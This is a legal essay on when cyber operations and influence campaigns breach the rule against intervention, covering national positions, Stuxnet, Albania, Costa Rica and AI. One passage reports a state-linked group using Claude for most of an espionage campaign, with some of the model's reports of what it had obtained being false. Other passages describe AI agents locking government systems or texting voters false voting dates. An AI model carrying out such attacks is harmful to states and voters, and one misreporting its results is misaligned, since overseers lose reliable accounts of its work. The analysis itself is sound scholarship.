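Support for rebels is the best example of interference that can be coercive without a demand. The Friendly Relations Declaration forbids such support and the Court treated it as a clear case of intervention, but neither requires the supporting state to have demanded anything. Foreign money and weapons help the rebels hold territory that the government can then no longer govern.

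Another example is premature recognition, in which a state recognises a breakaway region as independent before the region meets the legal conditions for statehood. Hersch Lauterpacht, an earlier editor of Oppenheim's treatise, wrote that lawyers generally agreed this was an act of intervention. Again, the recognising state need not demand anything, but it denies the other state's authority over part of its territory. This example fits the idea of coercion less well, because a foreign ministry's announcement does not stop anyone from governing the region. Lawyers who doubt that coercion is the right test can reasonably cite it as support.

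Coercion-as-control also relates differently to the reserved domain, the matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. In extortion, the demand must concern one of these matters, such as an alliance, but the harm can fall elsewhere, such as on fruit exports. Coercion-as-control involves no demand, so the act itself must take away the state's control over a reserved matter.

The main objection to this account is that it covers too much. Smoke drifting across a border may force the neighbouring state to spend public money on cleaning up, but nobody would call that intervention. Some governments avoid this result by requiring intent to take control away. Lawyers can also require the loss of control to be serious. Breaking into a single voting machine would not meet that requirement, but altering the count across a country would.

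Some cases remain difficult even with these limits. If paying rebels is coercive, it is unclear whether secretly paying a political party, a religious organisation or a newspaper is too. The recipients may change the country's politics, but they do it by persuading people, and the state's institutions keep working. American restrictions on selling advanced microchips to China are also difficult, because the United States imposed them to hold back China's chip industry, and they do limit what China can achieve. However, refusing to supply something is different from disabling what another state already has, and China has no right to American chips unless a trade agreement says otherwise. That distinction probably keeps most export controls outside the rule, although it would be less convincing if a poor country depended on one foreign supplier for all its medicine.

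Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Hybrid Threats and Grey Zone Conflict Symposium* (2024) that coercion is an outdated test for intervention in cyberspace. Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election had significant effects, although Russia gave the US government no ultimatum and did not force it into any decision. Kilovaty would therefore also count significant disruption of a political process, and perhaps manipulation, as intervention. This is a good argument against relying on coercion-as-extortion alone, but it is weaker against coercion-as-control, which requires no ultimatum and already covers an operation that shuts down an election. Coercion-as-control still leaves out manipulation, because a state whose citizens have believed a lie can still hold its election and count the votes.

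### Secret operations and failed ones

Extortion works only if the victim knows of the threat, but coercion-as-control can work without the victim's knowledge. Falsifying a vote count, for example, works best if it stays secret, because a government that discovered it would annul the election and hold another. Requiring the victim to know would exempt the most successful operations, or make them unlawful only once someone uncovered them. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts rejected such a requirement.

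Failed attempts at interference are harder to classify under coercion-as-control than under coercion-as-extortion. A threat puts pressure on the victim as soon as it arrives. But if a security service finds and deletes hostile code before polling day, the state never loses control of its election, so arguably no coercion has taken place.

The argument for counting a failed attempt as intervention relies on a comparison with coups. A state that bribes foreign generals to seize power has surely intervened, even if the police arrest the generals the night before. It would owe less reparation, though, because the injury was smaller. The comparison is persuasive for an operation that was ready to run and that only good defences stopped, but less so for an early intrusion that security staff remove within minutes. The generals had already accepted the money and turned against their government,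 whereas the intruder may still have been looking around.

### Was coercion ever the test?

Both accounts assume that the Court was right to make coercion essential. Helal (2025) argues in *Intervention, Force & Coercion* (*International Law Studies*, vol. 106) that the Court was wrong. Helal studied the drafting records of the three Inter-American treaties that first codified the rule, and the negotiations on the UN's two most influential declarations about it. Helal concludes that states never understood coercion as the defining element, and finds no support in this history for the definitions of coercion that some governments and scholars have recently adopted, especially for cyber operations.

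The wording of the Charter of the Organization of American States gives some support to the view that intervention need not involve coercion. The Charter forbids "any other form of interference" with a state's personality and separately forbids coercive economic and political measures. The Friendly Relations Declaration has a similar structure. If every intervention involved coercion, the separate ban on coercive measures would seem to add little.

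The best reply to Helal is that customary law depends on what states accept now, not on what delegates thought when the texts were drafted. Governments that have published positions on cyber operations have treated coercion as an essential element, and as of 2023 none had proposed to abandon it. This reply is weaker because most states have published nothing, and many developing countries have long wanted a wider rule. Still, a historical argument alone cannot displace a requirement that states keep repeating. Townley's *Intervention's Idiosyncrasies* also traces the negotiations but, unlike Helal, treats coercion as the crucial concept and tries to clarify it.

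Helal keeps coercion as a requirement, but ends the article by suggesting a "unified threshold" for intervention with and without force. An act would be coercive if it exerted pressure comparable in scale and effects to a violation of the ban on threatening or using force. This would presumably leave most economic sanctions outside the rule, which matches what states do. The threshold is harder to apply to acts that cause little visible damage. Falsifying a vote count causes no injury or physical destruction, and sending money to the contras was intervention but not a use of force. The threshold could cover such acts if loss of political control counted as an effect, but it would then closely resemble coercion-as-control with a requirement of seriousness.

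Webb also rejects coercion as the test and would replace it with consent. After studying more than 200 treaties, UN debates, decisions of the Court and two centuries of British legal writing, Webb concludes that the law does not distinguish between interference and intervention, and that either is unlawful if the target has not consented. An important part of the argument is a caveat in the Nicaragua judgment that other writers tend to omit. Just before discussing coercion, the Court said it would define "only those aspects of the principle which appear to be relevant" to the dispute. Because the dispute was about armed rebels, Webb infers that the Court defined only the part of the rule that overlaps with the ban on force.

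Webb also objects that a coercion test favours the interfering state, which may do anything to other states short of coercing them. For its own protection, Britain proposed a wider ban than the one its former legal advisers had described in their writings on international law. Its National Security Bill of 2022 prohibited foreign interference through misrepresentation as well as coercion.

The caveat deserves more attention than it gets, but it is not enough to prove the argument. The Court went on to say that coercion "defines" prohibited intervention, which would be odd wording if coercive intervention were only one of several prohibited kinds. A consent test would also forbid far too much, because governments do not consent to criticism from foreign ministers, or to a neighbour's decision to lower its taxes and attract their companies. The scholar Tom Farer remarked in 1985 that a literal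 reading of the declarations on intervention "would outlaw diplomacy" (cited in Seppänen and Smith, 2025, *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention*).

A state that freely agrees to an act cannot claim that the act coerced it. *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* (Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox, 2023) therefore examines consent in connection with states that ask others for help. A lack of consent shows only that an act was unwelcome. Something more is needed to make the act unlawful, and coercion is the only additional requirement that states have widely endorsed.

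### A rule that varies with the parties

China often alleges unlawful interference where most Western lawyers would see no coercion. In February 2022, Britain announced that it would expand a visa scheme for Hong Kong residents. The Chinese embassy in London said the policy "grossly interferes" in China's internal affairs and seriously violates international law. The embassy alleged interference again the following month, after the British foreign secretary, Liz Truss, criticised the use of Hong Kong's National Security Law against an organisation based in Britain. Neither the scheme nor the criticism threatened China with anything or stopped it from governing Hong Kong.

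Seppänen and Smith take such complaints seriously as legal claims, even though the complaints could be mere rhetoric and are confusing to translate, since the Chinese words *ganshe* and *ganyu* can each mean either interference or intervention. They reconstruct, from Chinese practice and scholarship, a doctrine in which the content of the rule depends on who is interfering with whom, in what context and for what purpose. They connect this doctrine with ideas that non-aligned states have promoted for at least 70 years. They also expect it to appeal to Western governments that want to challenge foreign influence on their democratic processes.

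The doctrine responds to a real problem, since the same act can mean very different things depending on how powerful the states are. But a general rule has to bind every state on the same terms. If the outcome can depend on who the parties are, a government cannot know in advance what it may do, and each state will decide that its own purposes are the acceptable ones. Seppänen and Smith themselves find the doctrine hard to reconcile with existing law. A severity threshold deals with unequal power more fairly. Under it, a threat from a country's largest creditor can be coercive when the same threat from a minor trading partner would not be, whether the creditor is China or the United States.

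### The locked payment system

An example shows how much depends on the choice between these accounts. A state's officers send an autonomous agent into the network of a neighbour's finance ministry, with orders to lock the system that pays salaries, pensions and suppliers. The agent does exactly what they ordered, so neither intent nor responsibility is in doubt. Public spending is within the neighbour's reserved domain. There are three versions of the story:

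- **(a)** The officers say they will unlock the system once the neighbour repeals a tax on foreign technology companies, which breaks no treaty. The neighbour refuses, and the system stays locked for a month.
- **(b)** The officers make no demand, and the system stays locked for a month.
- **(c)** The officers make no demand, and the system works again after an hour.

| Account | (a) Demand, one month | (b) No demand, one month | (c) No demand, one hour |
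|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, force threshold | No, unless the lock amounts to force | No | No |
| Extortion, violation-of-rights threshold | Yes, if the lock breaks another rule | No | No |
| Extortion, severity threshold | Probably | No | No |
| Control, with no minimum loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control, serious loss only | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Disruption of a political process | Only if paying the state's bills is a political process | Same as (a) | Probably not |
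| Unified threshold | Only if the pressure is comparable to force | Same as (a) | Almost certainly not |
| Lack of consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approach attributed to China | Depends on the states and the purpose | Depends on the states and the purpose | Depends on the states and the purpose |

Most of the accounts can treat (a) as intervention, but for different reasons. Under coercion-as-extortion, the protected matter is the tax and the locked system is only a means of pressure, while under coercion-as-control, the protected matter is the ministry's spending. The difference would matter if the tax did break a trade treaty. The neighbour would then have no right to keep the tax, so the extortion argument would fail. But the ministry would still have been unable to pay its pensioners, so the attacking state could still be responsible for intervention under coercion-as-control, unless it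 could justify the lock as a countermeasure.

The accounts differ most on (b). Pensioners go unpaid for as long as in (a), but there is no extortion without a demand, whichever threshold one prefers. This is a strong reason not to rely on coercion-as-extortion alone, since an attacker could avoid the rule by not saying what it wanted. Coercion-as-control gives a more sensible answer, but one that depends on how the ministry copes. If staff can make the payments by hand from the second day, the ministry still controls its spending, despite losing a convenient tool. If most of the population lives on public salaries and there is no backup, the effects might even meet the unified threshold.

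In (c), a consent test would treat an hour's interruption as intervention, just like a month's, and so would a version of coercion-as-control with no minimum. That is hard to accept, because intervention is supposed to be more serious than a violation of sovereignty. The analysis could change if the officers later told the neighbour to repeal the tax or lose the system for a month. That threat could be coercion-as-extortion even if they never touched the system again, and the hour's interruption would be proof that they could carry it out.

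When the hour falls also matters. If the lock began shortly before the deadline for a payment on the national debt, an hour could be enough to put the country in default. The ministry would have decided to pay and had the money, but the other state would have stopped it.

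## When does a disruptive cyber operation cross the line?

Governments would disagree about the locked payment system too. Almost all that have commented on the subject accept that a state must not hack another state's vote count to change it. They agree less about attacks that disable a finance ministry, a hospital or a power grid when the attacker demands nothing in return.

The number of states with a stated view has grown quickly, and in July 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, put it at over 100. This is higher than Khotcholava's 37 largely because it includes states that have only joined a common text of the African Union or the European Union, which is weaker evidence of what each member believes. Speaking for the African Group at the UN that month, Nigeria said that setting out legal positions remained each state's prerogative, according to the United Nations'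 *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate.

### Ten definitions of coercion

The table compares nine positions from the CCDCOE's collection with a newer one, *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). New Zealand updated its statement in June 2025, but *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 2025) keeps the 2020 definition of coercion. The table leaves out examples about disinformation. The labels in the last column are an interpretation of the governments' words, and the governments do not use them.

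| Position | What makes an operation coercive | Examples of disruption or tampering | Account it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (2019) | It compels a state to do, or not do, something against its will, with the goal of changing its behaviour | None, though elections are a protected matter | Closest to extortion |
| Australia (2020) | It effectively deprives a state of the ability to control, decide or govern inherently sovereign matters | Altering election results; intervening in the basic operation of parliament or the stability of the financial system | Control |
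| New Zealand (2020, kept in 2025) | The attacker intends to deprive the state of control over sovereign functions; the effects must also be significant | Changing a vote tally; stopping many people from voting; serious loss of function in health care, finance, electricity or telecoms | Control, serious loss only |
| Germany (2021) | It significantly influences or thwarts internal processes and manifestly bends the state's will | Disabling election technology, especially if this prevents the vote or substantially changes the result | Both, with a threshold of scale and effect |
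| United Kingdom (2022) | It deprives a state of "its freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely | Changing a vote count; stopping hospital computers, national energy supply, tax collection or monetary policy | Control, taking scale and effect into account |
| Canada (2022) | Its effects "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome" | Disabling an election commission days before the vote; disrupting a gas pipeline so that the state gives way in energy talks | Both |
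| Poland (2022) | It aims to influence decisions in the reserved domain | Preventing online tax filing; disrupting an election; blocking or altering a remote vote in parliament | Extortion in the definition, control in the examples |
| Denmark (2023) | It could compel a state to act as it otherwise would not, and is designed to have a decisive impact | Altering electronic ballots | Extortion in the definition, control in the example |
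| African Union (2024) | It is a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State" | None | Closest to extortion, but the pressure need not be irresistible |
| Thailand (2025) | It undermines sovereign functions or the free exercise of the reserved domain, even without a demand or an intention to compel | Significantly impairing elections, public administration, essential services or internal security | Control, judged mainly by severity |

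South Korea also published a position in July 2025. *National Position of the Republic of Korea* (Shin, 2025) reports that South Korea applies the non-intervention rule to cyberspace, but the paper describes no test for coercion. Shin finds that published positions mostly stay this general and avoid applying the law to particular scenarios. In the July 2026 debate, Italy said it planned to update its position in 2026, Estonia was revising its own for the third time, and Mauritius was waiting for final approval to publish its first.

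In that debate, Australia's delegate listed non-intervention among the areas where states had converged (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Australian Statement on International Law*, 2026). New Zealand's delegate said that the point at which an operation becomes coercive was "less settled". Both statements can be true, because states have converged on the rule's existence and on a few examples, but not on the threshold for coercion.

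### Why vote counts are the easy case

The United States, Israel and Iran agree on few points about cyber operations, but one is that manipulating another country's election results violates the non-intervention rule. The United States calls such manipulation a clear violation, although it reads the rule narrowly. Israel has endorsed the American wording, and Iran's armed forces list cyber manipulation of elections as an example of gross intervention.

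Even Denmark, which defines coercion in terms of compulsion, gives altered ballots as its example. Yet officials who install the wrong winner because they believe a false count think they are carrying out the voters' decision, so nobody has put pressure on their will. Falsifying a count also involves no demand. States' agreement that it is coercive is therefore the best evidence that they accept coercion-as-control, at least for elections.

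Austria accepts that manipulating election results could be intervention, but only if the attacker does it to compel a change in government policy. Taken literally, this condition would exclude a state that falsified a count only to humiliate its neighbour. Austria may not have meant to exclude that case, but its wording shows that some governments still look for a purpose behind the tampering.

### Disruption without a demand

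Norway gives the example of a state that temporarily shuts down another's power supply or telecommunications "in order to compel that State to take a course of action". On this view, a shutdown without that purpose would not be coercive. In the 2022 speech, by contrast, Britain's attorney general argued that disruptive operations may be coercive even if nobody can identify a specific thing the victim was forced to do or prevented from doing.

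Most definitions based on compulsion cover omissions as well as acts, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The attorney general gave the example of preventing a state from distributing tax revenue to fund essential services, and treated it as coercion even in the narrower sense. By that reasoning, the neighbour whose payment system stays locked for a month has been compelled not to pay its pensioners. The Dutch position could accommodate this if an involuntary failure to pay counts as a change in the state's behaviour. That would be an odd use of "behaviour", though, because the government's policy is the same and only its ability to carry it out has changed.

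Canada avoids the problem by listing the alternatives. Its pipeline example is extortion, because the attacker wants a concession in energy negotiations. In its election example, the attacker disables the election commission, which keeps many citizens from voting and changes the outcome, but seeks no concession. A definition that covers both examples seems closest to what governments treat as intervention.

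Short outages are harder to classify, and none of these governments sets a minimum duration. Germany and Ireland compare an operation's scale and effects with those of coercion outside cyberspace, and New Zealand requires significant effects. Poland says that any action preventing people from filing tax returns online would violate international law. Costa Rica's 2023 position is broader still, covering ransomware attacks "crippling or simply interfering with" a state's ability to run public services. Under the Polish and Costa Rican positions, even the one-hour lock on the payment system might be intervention.

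A fixed minimum duration would not work well, because the timing of an outage can matter as much as its length, as with the debt payment. In Canada's example, an election commission disabled a few days before the vote may not recover in time. Poland's tax example is convincing for an outage that runs past the filing deadline, but much less so for one that ends weeks before it.

### Stuxnet, Albania and Costa Rica

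Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. The software changed the speed of the centrifuges that enrich uranium while making the system appear normal to the operators. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges over several months. Iranian leaders played down the damage, and Iran never brought a legal claim for intervention.

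In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Haataja (2024) concludes that Stuxnet violated the non-intervention rule because its users intended to deprive Iran of the ability to run its enrichment programme. This is the coercion-as-control view, and it is open to challenge on whether enrichment fell within Iran's reserved domain, the matters a state may decide freely. From 2006 the UN Security Council required Iran to suspend enrichment, so Iran was arguably not free to continue the programme. Iran rejected those resolutions as unlawful, but a lawyer who accepts them should hesitate to call the sabotage intervention. Haataja says most analysts consider Stuxnet an unlawful use of force, and it could still be one, because the ban on force does not depend on the reserved domain.

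In July 2022 an attack on Albania's government networks took public websites and online services offline for several days. Albania had recently moved most public services online, so many people could not get them in person instead. Albania, the United States and Britain blamed Iran, which denied it. The attackers published messages criticising Albania for sheltering an exiled Iranian opposition group. In September Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, and a second attack then hit the police system that records border crossings. Prime Minister Edi Rama called the July attack state aggression, but did not accuse Iran of breaching the non-intervention rule.

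Albania could have made a respectable case that the July operation was a prohibited intervention. Deciding which foreigners to shelter is within its reserved domain, subject to its treaty obligations, and the messages linked the attack to that decision. If they amounted to a demand backed by the threat of further attacks, the operation was coercion-as-extortion. The argument from control is less certain. Albania lost the use of its main channel for public services, partly because officials disconnected systems to contain the attack, but Rama later said that the systems had recovered and the attackers had not irreversibly wiped the data. Britain or Thailand could reasonably classify this either way. The September attack looks more like revenge for breaking off relations. That would make it hard to describe as extortion, because the attacker would not have been demanding a new decision.

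Costa Rica suffered a longer disruption. In April 2022 Conti, a ransomware gang with links to Russia, broke into the finance ministry and other institutions. The ministry's tax and customs platforms were down for about two months, and customs officers went back to paper. After Costa Rica refused to pay the ransom, Conti urged Costa Ricans to pressure their government and threatened to overthrow it. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency. At the end of May a second gang attacked the public health system.

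The effects in Costa Rica would satisfy most versions of coercion-as-control, since the government lost its normal means of collecting taxes and controlling imports. But Costa Rica did not blame a state, and without a state behind the attack there was no breach of the non-intervention rule. According to Britain's 2022 speech, a state is responsible for what a ransomware gang does if it directs or controls the gang. Costa Rica therefore had the weaker claim even though its disruption lasted longer, which is an uncomfortable result.

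Costa Rica's position from the following year calls ransomware against public services a "prominent example" of a breach of the non-intervention rule, though its discussion of intervention does not mention Conti. Its delegate was more cautious in July 2026, and said only that coercive operations against essential services may raise questions under the rule, depending on the circumstances.

### Why governments accuse without naming the rule

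Albania could respond without relying on the non-intervention rule. New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade explains that a state may always hold another politically responsible for malicious cyber activity, and may always respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Breaking off diplomatic relations is one such act. A government can take either step without deciding whether the operation broke any law.

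A legal accusation brings more risk and often little extra benefit. New Zealand says the accuser must be sufficiently confident about which state was responsible, and may have to defend its decision in international proceedings. The accuser has no general duty to publish its evidence, but a government that relies on a secret source would rather avoid court. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also separates political from legal attribution, and urges caution with legal attribution to avoid escalation and preserve credibility.

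Intervention is also hard to prove, because the accuser has to show coercion and, under some positions, that the attacker intended it. A state that accepts a sovereignty rule can more easily allege a violation of sovereignty. Britain does not accept one, which helps explain why its lawyers have done so much to develop the non-intervention rule.

States with cyber forces have another reason for silence. If a government calls a three-day outage unlawful, others will quote its words when its own operation causes one. American military lawyers are aware of this kind of constraint. In 2020 the Department of Defense's general counsel said that its lawyers "must tread carefully" when they examine a proposed operation, even if only a few states have publicly called such conduct intervention. Shin likewise notes that vague positions often reflect strategic calculation. This plausibly explains why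 powerful states stay quiet, but it is less convincing for Albania, which had more to fear from attack than from being held to its own words. All such explanations are inferences, because governments seldom say why they leave something out.

The silence makes the law harder to establish. Brazil was right to tell the July 2026 session that a lack of formal protest cannot be interpreted as acquiescence. A victim may believe an attack was illegal but keep quiet to protect its sources. But unexplained silence is not evidence that the victim objected, either. Lawyers therefore have official lists of hypothetical attacks, but very few real attacks that a government has legally classified. Many delegations at the session asked for discussions based on scenarios. Estonia also asked states to exchange their experience of assessing planned operations and responding to unlawful ones. That would be more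 valuable, because it would show how governments apply the rule when their own interests are at stake.

### What AI changes

None of these three operations depended on modern AI, but Haataja counts Stuxnet as an autonomous capability. The computers at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's makers could not control it there and had to build every function into the code in advance. It spread, identified its target and did damage without further instructions. In that sense, governments have been dealing with autonomous cyber operations for well over a decade.

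To isolate the effect of AI, Haataja imagines an "AI Stuxnet" whose users give it only the goal of disrupting the centrifuges and let it learn how to do so. Haataja argues that if it caused the same damage as the real Stuxnet, the legal result would be the same, because its users would still have wanted to stop Iran's programme and succeeded. How the software did it would not matter. The risk would change, however. The real Stuxnet spread to computers in other countries but did no damage there, because its makers had written it for the exact equipment at Natanz. A system that works out its own methods is more likely to act in ways its users did not expect, which raises separate questions about intent.

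The law looks at effects because the rule protects a state's freedom to run its own affairs. A state that cannot count its votes has lost that freedom whether the cause is a hand-written program, an autonomous agent or a bribed official. Brazil applies the rule regardless of the means or medium, and the African Union applies it to the use of any instrument. A rule about particular tools would also soon be out of date, and an attacker could escape it by switching tools. The victim might not know which tool the attacker had used. The International Court of Justice took the same approach to the ban on force in 1996, when it held that the ban applies regardless of the weapons employed.

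AI can still change the outcome of a legal analysis by changing the facts. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the model's reports of what it had obtained were false. Models have become much more capable since then. Spying raises different legal issues from disruption, but both require getting into a network, and much of that work is the same.

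*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) warns that AI and other new technologies are "reducing the threshold for cyberattacks and conflicts between countries". The threshold here is practical. States that once lacked the staff for a difficult intrusion may now be able to attempt one, but an operation still has to cause as much harm as before to breach the non-intervention rule.

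Whether an outage is serious enough to cross the line depends largely on how long it lasts and whether the government has another way to do the job. AI may make serious outages easier to cause, because an attacker with enough agents could disrupt a ministry and its backup system together, or keep interfering while staff tried to restore the service. A lock on a payment system that would have lasted an hour could then last a month without any change in the attacker's aim. AI also helps defenders find intrusions and repair systems, so outages will not necessarily get longer overall. Either way, a lawyer would have to judge an attack's seriousness by what happened to the service, not by how sophisticated the agent was.

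The tool can also be evidence of the attacker's purpose. Investigators could learn a good deal about Stuxnet's purpose from its code, which specified the machines it was looking for. An AI agent may be a general-purpose model that received its goal in a one-sentence instruction, which may never leave the attacker's computers. Haataja notes that advanced AI systems can also behave in ways their developers do not understand. Because purpose may be harder to prove, the choice between national positions matters more. Thailand's test does not require a demonstrable motive, so it would be little harder to meet if the instructions stayed secret. New Zealand requires an intention to deprive the victim of control, but allows lawyers to infer it from the effects in some cases. Norway's infrastructure example would be the hardest to prove, because it depends on what the attacker wanted the victim to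 do.

Haataja is more worried about AI in automatic defence than in planned attacks. Haataja imagines a system called Chaos, which protects a government's networks and can strike back at the computers behind an attack. If Chaos only traced the attack to its source, few states would object. Disabling a foreign server might violate sovereignty, but it would breach the non-intervention rule only if the state using Chaos meant to coerce the other state. If the server also ran a town's payroll, Chaos would have to detect this within moments, and determine who was responsible for the original attack, before its operators could step in.

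Haataja considers planned offensive operations more predictable because states often build a capability for one target and know in advance what it should do. That was true of Stuxnet, but the assumption has become less reliable since 2024. A state can now give a general-purpose agent a goal and send it into an unmapped network, where it may have to make many of the same judgments as Chaos. The legal test stays the same, but other states will judge the officers who launch such an agent by its effects, and those officers know less about what the effects will be.

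## Can propaganda and persuasion by AI amount to coercion?

An AI agent can interfere in another state's politics by talking to voters, without breaking into any computer systems. Such persuasion is normally lawful. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, US President Barack Obama urged the British to stay and warned that outside the EU they would be at the "back of the queue" for an American trade deal. Obama was interfering in a decision that belonged to Britain, but voters knew who was speaking and could ignore his advice, and a majority voted to leave.

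Cambridge University Press' *Does Foreign Electoral Interference Violate International Law?* summarises the traditional view that spreading information in a foreign country does not amount to coercion. Schmitt (2018), in *Virtual Disenfranchisement*, points out that states have long spread true and false propaganda during each other's elections, and that governments that condemn it seldom call it illegal. Lawyers disagree about campaigns that hide who is behind them or deceive voters on a large scale.

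### Does a deceived voter still choose?

In a later article, Schmitt calls election disinformation spread by autonomous tools a noxious form of influence, but not necessarily a coercive one, because voters can still decide whom to vote for. On this view, an operation is coercive only if it removes an option or makes it so unattractive that a reasonable state would no longer consider it.

The law can condemn a lie without calling it coercion, even if a choice based on that lie is not free. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon invented a tumour, for example, has not really consented. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state escape a treaty that another state obtained by fraud, but it deals with coercion in separate articles, which supports Schmitt's distinction.

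Schmitt allows for exceptions. In the 2018 article, he suggests that Russian operatives who posed as Americans in 2016 arguably took away voters' freedom of choice, because people cannot fairly judge a message if they don't know that a foreign government is behind it. The objection is to the speaker's false identity, whether or not the message is true. The argument also depends on accepting indirect causation, since the posts could change the result only through voters' decisions. Most of the experts behind *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, including Schmitt, thought an indirect effect was enough, but others disagreed.

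Wheatley (2019), in *Regulating the Frontiers of Hybrid-Warfare*, distinguishes manipulation from coercion. If an intelligence agency releases a convincing fake video of a foreign president committing a sexual offence, hoping to make the president lose the next election, Wheatley considers this only manipulation, because voters still make up their own minds. But a sustained campaign can be coercive if it aims to pollute public debate so badly that people can no longer make a meaningful choice. Wheatley compares this to gaslighting, in which an abuser makes a partner doubt their own sanity to control them.

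Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, took a broader view of coercion. On this view, fake news is coercive whenever a state designs it to change how people vote, and so is disinformation meant to paralyse policy or manipulate the population's opinions.

The broader view is hard to reconcile with Wheatley's own definition, under which a coercing state wants to be certain of the result. A fake video makes a president's defeat more likely but cannot guarantee it. The 2019 view is more plausible, but gaslighting is a poor comparison for an election, because an abuser can isolate one person, while millions of voters keep talking to each other and following their own country's news. Wheatley accepts that an outside power can hardly ever control another state's information environment, though social media makes it easier. The argument about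 policy paralysis is stronger. If false stories persuade so many people to refuse a vaccine that a vaccination programme collapses, the state can no longer carry out its policy, which comes close to coercion-as-control.

In *Electoral Cyber Interference, Self-Determination and The Principle of Non-Intervention in Cyberspace*, Tsagourias (2019) starts from self-determination, a people's right to choose its own government and political system. Tsagourias argues that because a government gets its authority from the people, the non-intervention rule should first protect the process in which the people form their will. Lawyers usually ask instead whether a foreign state has coerced the government. On this view, a foreign state that takes control of the process, for example by combining disinformation with false identities, can coerce a state without putting pressure on any official.

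This explains well why elections deserve protection, which few people doubted, but it is less helpful in deciding when deception becomes control. Political parties, broadcasters and advertisers all shape what voters believe, sometimes dishonestly, and it is hard to say at what point any of them controls those beliefs.

Schmitt has also objected that self-determination does not apply where the "people" are all the citizens of an existing state. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Foreign Election Interference* (2022), Philipp Rothkirch replies that the two main UN human rights covenants give the right to "all peoples", and that their drafters did not mean to limit it to colonies. Rothkirch concludes that election disinformation by a foreign state violates the covenants. If so, the injured state has a useful second argument, but it still has not shown coercion.

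### What governments say about disinformation

The table shows how some of the national positions in the CCDCOE's collection deal with influence operations.

| Position | What it treats as possible intervention | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran (2020) | Engineering public opinion just before an election; mass messages to voters meant to affect the result | No stated limit |
| New Zealand (2020) | A prolonged, coordinated disinformation campaign during a pandemic | It must significantly undermine the public health response |
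| Germany (2021) | Disinformation that deliberately incites riots or civil strife and so disrupts an election; dissuading large groups from voting | Scale and effect must be comparable to coercion outside cyberspace |
| Italy (2021) | None yet, but it wants more study of operations that manipulate voting behaviour | Coercion must compel the state to act or not act |
| Norway (2021) | Hacking and leaking confidential information to alter an election result | Activity that is merely influential or persuasive does not count |
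| Canada (2022) | None | Persuasion and propaganda are not coercion |
| Poland (2022) | A wide-scale, targeted disinformation campaign | Especially if it causes unrest that the state has to respond to |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Misleading voters about the vote itself, candidates, polls or results | No stated threshold |
| Denmark (2023) | None | Persuasion, criticism and public diplomacy are not enough |

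Germany, Poland and New Zealand are mainly concerned with disinformation that stops a public process from working, such as an orderly vote or a public health campaign. Germany compares inciting violence to supporting insurgents, and courts and governments already accept that such support is coercive. Only Costa Rica and Iran come close to saying that deceiving voters about their options could amount to coercion.

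States were similarly divided in older UN votes. In 1989, 113 states supported a General Assembly resolution that declared attempts to sway foreign elections incompatible with the Friendly Relations Declaration, while 23 voted against and 11 abstained. Later versions, the last in 2005, won even less support, according to Völkerrechtsblog. A customary ban on election propaganda would need much wider agreement.

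### Four kinds of deception

False claims about candidates are the least likely to be coercive. AI can make them more convincing with deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated recordings and pictures. The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* warns that deepfakes can undermine trust in democratic institutions without compelling a government to do anything. A deepfake released on the morning of an election is especially harmful because the candidate has no time to answer it. Even then, people vote for the candidate they want, although false information has led them to want the wrong one.

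Lies about how or when to vote can stop people from voting. If an AI agent texts a voter the wrong date and the voter turns up a day late, they lose their vote without having changed their mind. Schmitt's argument that deceived voters still choose therefore does not apply, and New Zealand says intervention could include depriving a significant part of the electorate of the ability to vote. The number of people affected matters, though. Misleading a hundred voters would not take away a state's control of its election, but keeping a whole region from voting might.

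Impersonating an official can be coercive, depending on what the impersonator says. A minister's cloned voice praising a candidate is just another false claim. But if a cloned voice of the head of the electoral commission orders polling stations to close, and the staff obey, the foreign state has taken over part of the election. Many cases fall in between. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden told them to skip the state's primary and save their vote for November. An American political consultant was behind the calls, so no state had broken the rule against intervention. If a foreign state had made them, whether they were coercive would depend largely on whether people took them as advice or believed that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in November.

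In a hack-and-leak operation, a state steals private documents and publishes them to influence politics abroad. Norway says this can be intervention, but it is hard to see what makes it coercive. The theft wrongs the owner of the documents, but voters may learn something true from them, and Wheatley notes wide agreement that a state may give foreign citizens factual information. Any forgeries in the leak are false claims like any others. Blackmail would be a much clearer case of coercion. A state that threatens to publish a minister's emails unless the minister changes a policy is using coercion-as-extortion, even if every email is genuine.

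### The 2016 US election

In 2016, hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body, and WikiLeaks published them. The emails showed that the committee had favoured Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders. Russian operatives also posed as Americans on social media, and their Facebook posts reached 126 million people, according to press reports that Wheatley cites. American intelligence agencies blamed the Russian government and concluded that it wanted to undermine faith in American democracy and damage Clinton's chances. Russia denied responsibility. US prosecutors later indicted Russian military intelligence officers and the Internet Research Agency, the company behind many of the false accounts.

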